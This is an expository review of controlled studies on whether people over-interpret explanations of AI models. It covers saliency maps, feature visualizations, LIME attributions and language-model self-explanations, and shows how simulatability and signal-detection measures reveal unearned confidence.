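# Do People Over-Interpret Explanations of AI Models? Evidence from Controlled Studies

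## What over-interpretation is and how it could be measured

Most modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can see all of these numbers and still not know why a network labelled one photograph a dog and the next a wolf. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations. In this field, an explanation is anything shown to a person as an account of why a model gave an output or what some part of the model responds to.

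Demand for explanations comes partly from law. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. They also note that only the full model, with all its weights, describes the mechanism completely. Any other explanation leaves gaps that readers have to fill. Over-interpretation is filling those gaps with claims about the model that the explanation doesn't support.

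### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the scores might be high for income and near zero for postcode. When the input is an image, the parts are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. A typical saliency map might show a red glow over the beak in a photograph of a gull.

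Feature visualizations illustrate what activates a unit, which is a single neuron or channel in a network. To make one, a program typically starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step until they activate the unit strongly. The result might look like a swirl of fur, and a researcher might then call the unit a fur detector. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that such images show which features a network can use, but not which ones it used for a particular photograph.

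Language models can also produce explanations in words. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked whether Aristotle used a laptop might write that Aristotle died in 322 BC and that laptops appeared in the twentieth century, and then answer no. A model can also write a justification after it has answered. Both kinds of explanation read like a person's account of their own thinking, but the model may have reached its answer in a different way. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

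### Reading too much into a faithful explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose the gull heatmap is perfectly faithful, and the pixels around the beak contributed most to the answer "gull". A viewer who concludes that the network knows what a beak is still goes beyond what the heatmap shows. The network may be responding to a patch of yellow or a sharp edge against the sky, and the heatmap would highlight the same pixels.

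Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that their network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap was brightest on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe, but nobody can tell from the map alone whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. The heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body for almost every bird, whatever its species, so a bright head is little help in working out what sets a flicker apart. When the researchers split the map into the contributions of separate channels, the most important feature was a dotted texture on the torso. That finding also depends on interpretation, because the researchers named the channels "dots" or "red spot" after looking at example pictures, and they call this understanding subjective.

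In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) illustrates the point with two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One highlights the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the husky map could easily conclude that the network had picked out the features of a husky. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that such maps may also prime people to focus on the highlighted features and discount important ones that are not highlighted.

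People can also over-interpret explanations of text classifiers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied classifiers that work in two stages: one component selects some words, and a second component sees only those words and gives the answer. The selected words are a faithful explanation in the usual sense, because the second component saw nothing else. But readers may also infer, for instance, that the words summarize the text, or that the first component picked them before the answer was settled. Jacovi and Goldberg list six such claims that a reasonable person might make and argue that the two-stage design guarantees none of them. The first component could decide the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it selects, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end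 for the other. To test whether this was possible, they trained a separate network to guess the classifiers' decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews, it guessed one classifier's decisions correctly 69% of the time, against 50% for chance. They note that this does not prove the classifier used such a code, only that nothing prevented it.

What an explanation supports is sometimes a matter of judgement, so a study has to set a standard before it can find that people over-interpreted one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators read a model's explanation that compared two lifespans and judged whether it settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, because the method applies to any pair of animals. Others thought it did not, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. To resolve this,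 the researchers asked whether the explanation, the original question and the original answer together logically entail an answer to the new question, and they left cases where they do not out of the score. This standard is strict, and it excludes many inferences that people ordinarily draw from explanations.

Two other faults lead to similar mistakes. One is an unfaithful explanation that people read correctly. Rudin imagines software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but never race. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a simpler model meant to explain the software could imitate its predictions fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A judge who believed this would have understood the explanation correctly but would be wrong about the software. Teaching judges to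 read more carefully would not help, because the fault is in the explanation method.

The other is misplaced trust, which concerns the model's answers rather than its workings. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, found that people tend to infer that an AI is right when the map highlights informative areas, and that maps can lead them to agree with wrong predictions. A person can accept a wrong answer without any view of how the model reached it, or over-read a heatmap and still reject the answer. But over-reading and misplaced trust often occur together. For example, a doctor who sees the right part of a scan highlighted and concludes that the model has recognized a tumour has a reason to accept the diagnosis.

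### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers cannot directly observe what a person has taken from a heatmap, so they usually test simulatability, meaning how well the person can predict the model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of this test on text and tabular data. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output on an altered version of that input. For example, they might see that a model rated a film review positive, then predict whether it would still do so if "bittersweet" were changed to "teary".

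To find out what the explanation adds, researchers can ask twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), x is the original input, y the model's answer, x_cf the altered input and e the explanation. The predictor P makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x_cf)  and  ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x_cf)

The difference in accuracy between the two is the estimated effect of e. When the predictors are people, some of that difference could come from practice or second thoughts. Researchers can estimate how much by having another group answer twice without seeing an explanation.

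Success at this task is evidence of understanding because a false idea about a model should eventually lead to a wrong prediction. For example, a viewer who thinks the network has learned to recognize beaks in general will expect it to recognize one at an odd angle, and may be wrong.

People can predict a model's outputs well without understanding how it works. The easiest way to do this is to work out the right answer and assume that the model will get it too. Participants in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) expected an image classifier to be right in 73% of trials, and with a very accurate model that assumption alone would produce a good score. Hase and Bansal ruled out this strategy by balancing the inputs that the model got right against those it got wrong. Rudin's prisoner example raises a harder problem, because a person who had learned the false rule about race would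 predict the software's outputs fairly accurately while being mistaken about how it works. Hong and Roth therefore do not treat better prediction as a sign that an explanation is faithful. A wrong prediction does not prove over-interpretation either, since the explanation may have had no bearing on the change and the person may simply have guessed.

### Four signs of over-interpretation

Explanations may raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict yes-or-no answers from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. With a written explanation, mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Points on the confidence scale don't correspond to fixed percentages, so we can't tell from these figures how confident someone who is right 63% of the time should be. People may have been underconfident at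 first. A small study can also miss a real gain in accuracy.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) faced a related difficulty in *Perceived System Predictability*. They used a simple classifier that labels sentences positive or negative by adding up word scores, and showed people the sizes of those scores as either heatmaps or bar charts. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the classifier than those who saw bar charts, but the format had no detectable effect on how accurate their predictions were. The researchers acknowledge that heatmaps may have inflated the feeling or bar charts may have depressed it. In groups that saw no explanations, adding random noise to the classifier made people's predictions worse, but their feeling of predictability held steady, so some unearned confidence exists even without explanations.

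Another sign of over-interpretation is that a placebo explanation works as well as the real one. A placebo looks like an explanation but carries no relevant information about the case, such as a heatmap that belongs to a different photograph. If people feel that they understand the model equally well after either, the content of the real explanation did not produce the feeling. Comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot show this. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants rated their understanding of an AI's recommendations at 3.84 with explanations and 3.67 without, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of having something to read. Placebo tests also have limits. People may respond equally to both displays because they ignored them, not because they over-interpreted them. A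 real explanation may also do better than its placebo because of one useful fact, even if readers draw several unsupported conclusions from the rest.

People may also find the same kind of meaning in output from a random network. Randomizing a network's weights destroys what it learned, so if viewers see dog faces in its feature visualizations too, the faces are not evidence of learning and may be a case of pareidolia, the perception of a meaningful pattern in a meaningless stimulus. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) raises a similar possibility for saliency methods, that they "generate outputs that appear meaningful to humans but are unrelated to the models". This control does not establish whether the apparent meaning comes from the viewer, the method or the photograph. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, as Rudin notes, and a method that traces edges will outline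 the dog in a dog photograph whatever the network has learned. Viewers who find nothing in the random network's output may also still misread the trained network's.

The most direct sign of over-interpretation is that people state a wrong rule for the model, which a researcher can recognize only by knowing the right one. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them and established that the networks relied far more on the picture than on the caption. Participants then looked at saliency maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With one network's maps of cab photographs, they rated the caption as more important.

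That result could still be due to the maps, since a person who answers "caption" when a map highlights the caption has read it correctly. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, 2022) removed this ambiguity by asking only about what the display encoded. Crowdworkers saw sentences in which shading showed each word's importance, and judged how important the words were. Irrelevant properties such as word length influenced their judgements.

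Outside cases that researchers set up, the correct rule is usually unknown, and some interpretations are too vague to be shown wrong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents, cites a published claim that the agent noticed a diver on the screen but that the diver was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". The survey classifies this claim as unfalsifiable. Asking people for a rule can also prompt them to invent one on the spot, and people may act on a false rule without ever stating it.

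### Sensitivity and response bias

An explanation can change people's answers by helping them tell cases apart or by making them more likely to say "yes" to every case. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two effects separately.

Take an invented experiment with 200 photographs of birds. In 100 of them the classifier's answer depends on the beak, and in the other 100 it does not; the researcher knows which, having painted over each beak and run the classifier again. For every photograph a participant says whether the answer depends on the beak. A "yes" is a hit if it does and a false alarm if it does not. Sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c, are then

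d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. *Flowers in the Attic*, a study in which people looked for faces and flowers in visual noise, uses the same definitions: a d′ of 0 means performance at chance, a negative c a leaning towards "yes" and a positive c a leaning towards "no".

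| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| With heatmaps | 80 | 63 | 58.5% | 0.51 | −0.59 |

Heatmaps raised the participant's hit rate from 60% to 80%, but they also raised the false alarm rate from 40% to 63%, and d′ did not change. The participant now says far more often that the classifier used the beak, including in photographs where the beak makes no difference, and is no better at telling those photographs from the ones where it does. A researcher who counted only hits would report the change as an improvement.

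Leaning towards "yes" can be sensible. If the answer depended on the beak in nine out of ten photographs, the participant would do well to say "yes" most of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the same measures to accepting or rejecting an AI's advice, finds that readiness to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Participants who answer "yes" to every photograph also pose a practical problem, because their hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of how mental imagery affects perception, handled extreme rates by adding half a response to the relevant count.

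## Experiments on images that show what a unit responds to

Since 2020, several groups have tested whether the synthetic images known as feature visualizations help people predict how a unit will respond to ordinary photographs.

### How the images are made

Programs usually adjust the random starting pixels by gradient ascent. The network's weights stay fixed, so the activation of the chosen unit is a function f(x) of the input image x. At each step, the program computes how a small change to each pixel would affect f, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives this step as

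x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where η sets the size of the shift. The program repeats the step, often hundreds or thousands of times, until the activation stops rising. The result is a local maximum: no small change would improve it, but a quite different image might activate the unit more.

In this plain form the procedure tends to produce something like television static, which activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore add regularization, which steers the search towards images that people can read. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general aim as finding

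x* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty for unrealistic images and λ sets its weight. Some versions penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step. Others keep shifting, rotating and rescaling the image, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A widely used method that Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published in 2017 combines about ten such transformations with a technique that favours broad shapes over fine detail.

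These are choices about how the picture should look, so viewers may be seeing what the designers put in. When Fel and colleagues removed the transformations from the 2017 method, the activation of the target unit rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the images became less like real photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) report in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that developers refined the procedure to produce the best-looking images, mostly on a single network, GoogLeNet. The settings that worked there did not carry over well to other networks, and the values that the first authors judged best sometimes differed between two units in the same layer.

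Still, a penalty on fine detail contains no information about dogs, so if a dog's face appears in the image, something in the network must have favoured it. Simple regularization is more likely to hide a feature the unit responds to than to add a false one. Blurring, for example, also removes sharp edges that may matter to the unit. False features are a more serious worry for methods that search only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that nobody can then tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

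### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first test of whether these images help people predict how units inside a network respond. It used the 2017 method on GoogLeNet, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. In the standard version of the task, participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Exactly one was correct, so a general tendency to say "yes" could not raise anyone's score.

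Ten people who already knew about such networks took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, and close to the chance level of 50% with no reference images. The researchers also included real photographs that strongly activated the unit, as a simple baseline. With these, participants were right 92% of the time, answered almost four seconds faster and were more often very confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

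In some trials of the second experiment, participants saw only one strongly activating image. They still scored about 65% when the image was synthetic and 73% when it was a photograph. This is good evidence that feature visualizations carry real information about a unit, because imagined patterns would not help people predict what the network computes.

Borowski and colleagues also compared 10 experts with 13 lay people and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.44). When they analyzed each kind of reference image separately, participants did not do significantly better on nine units hand-picked for their clear visualizations than on 36 random ones. Participants did do significantly better on the hand-picked units when the researchers pooled the two kinds (p = 0.035), and the researchers concluded that any such effect is small. The study had so few participants that it could have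 missed moderate differences in both comparisons.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could, to estimate the most that the images could help. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the unit, then took one of the two test photographs from roughly the top hundred and the other from the bottom twenty. If a unit responds to floppy ears, for example, the strongly activating photograph might show a spaniel and the other a lorry. A participant who thinks the unit responds to dogs, fur or the colour brown will also correctly choose the spaniel. Telling these ideas apart would take photographs of more similar things, such as a spaniel and a terrier. The 82% is therefore an upper bound on how well people could predict the unit across ordinary photographs, and it doesn't show how many participants understood what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues write that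 they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not say how they did it.

### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a much larger test of the same kind, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers. When the test photographs were extreme and the references were real photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time on every network. Synthetic images helped less on every network where the researchers tried them. Newer networks, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

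For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by drawing the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top, so that it still activated the unit more than about 99% of others did. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with real photographs. One possible objection is that a unit might respond to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else just below. The researchers expected the unit to behave similarly in both places because they found a single peak of activations with a smooth tail and no separate cluster of extreme values. This makes the objection less likely but does not rule it out.

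The workers also rated their confidence on a three-point scale. When they had seen real photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their unconfident ones for almost all the networks. When they had seen synthetic images, this was true for at most two. This suggests that some of the workers who felt sure of what a synthetic image showed were reading too much into it.

Even the scores on the easy version were partly inflated. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. They could still see the weakly activating references and rule out whichever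 test photograph resembled those, without knowing what the unit did respond to. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 led by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but it scored only 23 points above its baseline, against about 26 for ViT-B/32. This problem does not affect the single-image result in Borowski's second experiment, because those trials included no weakly activating images.

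### Covering part of a photograph

Advocates of feature visualization had argued that synthetic images could show people what causes a unit's response in a way that photographs cannot. A unit that responds to feathers will be activated by photographs of birds, but these also contain beaks, claws and sky. They expected a synthetic image to contain only what contributes to the activation.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, one with a square patch placed where it reduced the activation most and one with the patch placed where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose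 the copy that activated the unit more.

In the study, each of 323 crowd workers saw one of five displays: synthetic images, photographs that strongly activated the unit, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot, or no reference images. Workers with no reference images were right 60% of the time. All four kinds of reference image raised this to between 66% and 68%, with no significant differences among them. Inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two first authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better when they took it.

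The 60% shows how far people can get by guessing. These workers knew nothing about the unit, but they could draw on general expectations about which parts of a photograph matter. To find out which expectations would work, the researchers scored several simple rules on the same trials:

- The object rule picks the copy in which the patch hides less of the main object. The researchers judged this by eye, and counted the third of trials with no clear answer as coin flips. It was right 63% of the time.
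- The variance rule picks the copy in which the patch covers a plainer area, such as blue sky. It also scored 63%.
- The centre rule picks the copy whose patch is further from the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to place their subject. It did less well.
- The saliency rule uses a model of human gaze and picks the copy whose patch covers the area that people are less likely to look at. It too fell short of 63%.

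Of these rules, the workers' choices agreed most with the saliency rule and least with the centre rule. The researchers did not calculate agreement for the object rule. Perhaps people assumed that whatever caught their own eye also activated the unit. This assumption has some basis, because a network trained to name objects will often respond to prominent things. But viewers bring the assumption with them, and may then think a feature visualization confirms it.

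People who saw feature visualizations scored some 17 points above chance, but people who saw no reference images scored 10 points above chance, and a rule about main objects scored 13. Without the group that saw no references, the visualizations would have appeared to account for all 17 points. Workers who saw synthetic images also agreed relatively little with one another about individual trials, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the images clearly isolate a cause.

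These results do not support the causal claim, since ordinary photographs helped just as much even though they contain other details, such as birds' beaks and sky. But the results do not refute the claim for every case. A square patch of fixed size cannot exactly cover a feather or an eye, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that this limits how precisely the task can test causal understanding. They also tested only one network and one way of making the images.

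### Better-looking images

Fel and colleagues later used a similar task to test their own method, MACO. Any picture can be described as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average values in natural photographs and uses gradient ascent to change only the positions. This keeps out the static without a long list of transformations or a second network.

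The analysis covered 174 of the 191 people recruited online, excluding 17 who had scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw MACO images, MACO images with the unimportant areas made transparent, images from the 2017 method, or a blank space. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with plain MACO images as with the blank space, and about twice as high with the transparent version. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with no images would therefore be right about 79% of the time with plain MACO images and about 75% with the transparent version. Results with the 2017 method did not differ significantly from those with the blank space.

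MACO images therefore help people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. But the units in this study came from the network's output layer, where each stands for a named class such as broccoli, hot dog or cowboy boot. A viewer who recognizes broccoli in the image knows which object to look for and can use their own knowledge of broccoli to make the prediction. The word "broccoli" might have helped just as much, but the study had no group that saw only the word. Hidden units, which Zimmermann and colleagues tested, have no such names, so the result may not apply to them.

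The study also shows how much the score without explanations depends on task details. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the patches as the 2021 study had. One patch often landed on the background, and participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. Before the main study, the researchers moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

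VITAL, a method from Görgün and colleagues, goes further towards realism. It adjusts an image until the activity it produces in the network's layers resembles the activity that real photographs produce, rather than maximizing a unit's activation. Participants in a 58-person study rated VITAL's images as better matches for a given class name than images from older methods. Görgün and colleagues warn that such ratings are the most open to bias, because the name reveals what the image is supposed to show. They therefore also asked participants to label images without any hint, and the labels for VITAL's images came closest to the true class.

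This shows that people can recognize what the images depict. It is weaker evidence that the images reveal how the network works, because for a class such as "pineapple", VITAL imitates photographs of pineapples. A network might identify pineapples partly by something irrelevant in the background. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image showing such a flaw may have to look unnatural, so a method that aims for realism could hide the flaw by producing a convincing pineapple.

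### Pointing to a feature and naming it

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so any one description of it is incomplete. Newer studies therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Colin and colleagues tested such features from six image networks in a study with 377 people. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where in those photographs the feature was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence.

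On the clicking task, a spot with average activation scored 50 and the spot with the highest activation scored 100. Typical scores ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the network, so participants often had a fair idea of where a feature would appear. But a person without an explanation might well score above 50 by clicking on the main object, as the object rule did in the 2021 study. Participants also saw all three kinds of material together, so the scores cannot show what the synthetic image contributed.

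The researchers used another AI model, CLIP, to score how well each description matched small crops of the photographs, taken where the feature was most active. Typical scores for the six networks ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, while a description of an unrelated feature would average 0.19. This measure can give high scores to over-interpretations. If a feature responds to a curved dark edge that happens to occur on dogs' ears, the crops will show dogs' ears, and "dog's ear" will score well.

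Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had understood a network's features. Average confidence varied little between networks, from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale. It was highest for DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a prime example of an interpretable network. Yet participants' clicks were least accurate for DINOv2, and their descriptions of its features agreed least with one another.

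## Experiments on attributions: can people predict the model better?

Attributions explain a model's outputs rather than the units inside it, so researchers can test them by asking people to predict those outputs. The results range from large gains in people's accuracy to clear losses.

### How LIME computes an attribution

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, an attribution method that needs no access to the inside of a model. LIME makes many altered copies of an input by removing parts at random, such as words from a text or patches from a photograph, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a score for each part, such that adding up the scores of the parts present in a copy comes close to the model's output for that copy. The scores are the values that minimize

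Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output and g(z) is a constant plus the scores of the parts that remain in z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. To keep the explanation readable, LIME gives scores to only a small number of parts.

Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "not funny" and outputs a probability that it is positive. Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions of the review, so LIME can use each once. Suppose also that a version's weight halves with each word removed.

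| Words kept | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Weight | LIME's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| not funny | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |
| funny | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The best fit has a constant of 0.77, a score of −0.60 for "not" and a score of 0 for "funny". "Funny" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90 when it stands alone and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.10 when it follows "not", and with these weights the two effects cancel out. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores "funny". LIME's calculation is correct, but a sum of separate scores cannot represent a word whose effect depends on another word. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

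They also ran an experiment in which LIME helped people find a model's real rule. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to answer "wolf" when a photograph contained snow. They showed 27 people ten of its answers, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the same people saw LIME's explanations of those answers, 25 mentioned snow, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look could account for some of this change, but probably not all of it, since the number who mentioned snow more than doubled.

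### Separating the explanation from other sources of success

In many early tests people could predict a model for reasons that had nothing to do with understanding it. Hase and Bansal made four design choices to prevent this:

- They tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained, because an explanation can give the answer away. LIME's display, for example, includes a predicted probability.
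- They measured how well people did after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They balanced the model's right and wrong answers, so that nobody could succeed by working out the truth.
- They required a prediction for every input. Otherwise a method that covers only a few easy cases could look better than it is.

Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. Some tests used a network that labels extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. Others used a network that predicts from a table of personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual simulation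 test, the explanation of the original input stayed in view while students made their predictions.

Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave scores for five words or variables. Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes a positive answer very likely. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the model's answer flipped. Prototype used a separate network that classified an input by its similarity to known cases, and showed students the closest case. Composite combined the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy after students saw the explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Each response counts towards one kind of data and one kind of test.

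| Method | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
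| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant: LIME with personal data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). In twenty comparisons, about one should reach significance by chance alone, so neither gain is secure without replication.

The other results are too imprecise to show that explanations are useless. Most of the intervals extend about 9 points or more in each direction. LIME's effect on film reviews, for example, could be anything from a loss of almost 9 points to a gain of more than 10. A benefit of 5 points would matter in practice, and this study could easily have missed it. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

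Scores rose with all five methods in the counterfactual test, by 6 points on average, while the average change in the forward test was close to zero. One possible reason is that students in the forward test could not look back at the explanations, and some told the researchers they had trouble retaining what they had learned. Another possible reason is practice, because everyone answered the same questions first without explanations and then with them.

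Individual questions suggest why explanations sometimes failed. In one question where accuracy rose, however, the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The edit kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had given positive scores, and replaced "sucks", which had a negative score, with a similar word. This suggested that the model's answer would stay positive, and it did. Among students who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, the number who were right rose from three to five out of six.

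In the question where "bittersweet" became "teary", other words changed too, and the answer flipped to negative. Anchor's rule was that a review containing "bittersweet" would be positive. The rule covers only reviews that contain the word, but a student might take it to mean that the review would be negative without it. LIME scored all five of its words close to zero, so its explanation didn't suggest that changing them would flip the answer. Only 7 of 13 students were right.

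*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* used a different design and found a modest benefit for image classifiers. In the study, 64 people looked at 12 photographs and a network's answers, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in a similar photograph. Half of them also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples. Those who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The two groups contained different people, so practice cannot explain the difference.

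### Maps that made people worse at guessing errors

In one task, saliency maps made people less accurate at predicting a network's mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that the network had mislabelled. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the network's wrong one from five options. Some also saw five saliency maps of each photograph, made by three methods.

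The maps reduced workers' accuracy from 81% to 73% in one experiment and from 73% to 63% in another. In the first experiment, most workers took part both with and without maps but saw different photographs in each condition. The second used the same photographs in both conditions, with different workers. Because the two designs have different weaknesses, finding a drop in both makes it less likely that unusually hard photographs or careless workers caused it.

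Workers without maps scored far above the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the researchers had drawn the other four options at random from about a thousand labels. If a network has mislabelled a husky, for instance, and the options are "malamute", "teapot", "canoe", "violin" and "lemon", a worker needs only to pick the thing that looks most like a husky. Maps could then do more harm than good by distracting workers from this strategy. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% without maps to 66% with them when the network had confused similar-looking things, and from 59% to 41% when it had apparently relied on the background. When the network had used only part of an object, or had labelled a different object in the picture, accuracy was slightly higher with maps in both experiments, though not significantly.

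Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may not have captured enough of what the network did, or that heatmaps may be a poor way to convey it. Because the workers saw all five maps together, the study cannot show whether one good map alone would have helped. Shen and Huang also did not ask workers what they had concluded from the maps, so the losses could come from distraction rather than false beliefs about the network.

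### Changing a model's answer without being able to predict it

People may learn something useful from an explanation and still fail to predict the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with classifiers that distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time at this task and the classifiers almost 90%, so participants' own judgments of whether a review was real were little help in predicting the classifiers. For each review, the 173 participants guessed a classifier's answer, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident of that answer without changing what the review said about the hotel. During training, highlights showed which words counted towards "real" or "fake", and participants immediately saw the effect of each edit. In the test, they still saw the effects but had no explanations.

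One classifier was a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word in a review. Participants who saw the weights predicted its answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who did not, a difference well within the range of chance. The weights are a completely faithful explanation, and researchers often regard linear models as easy to understand. One likely reason the weights didn't help is that people cannot add them up for a whole review in their heads.

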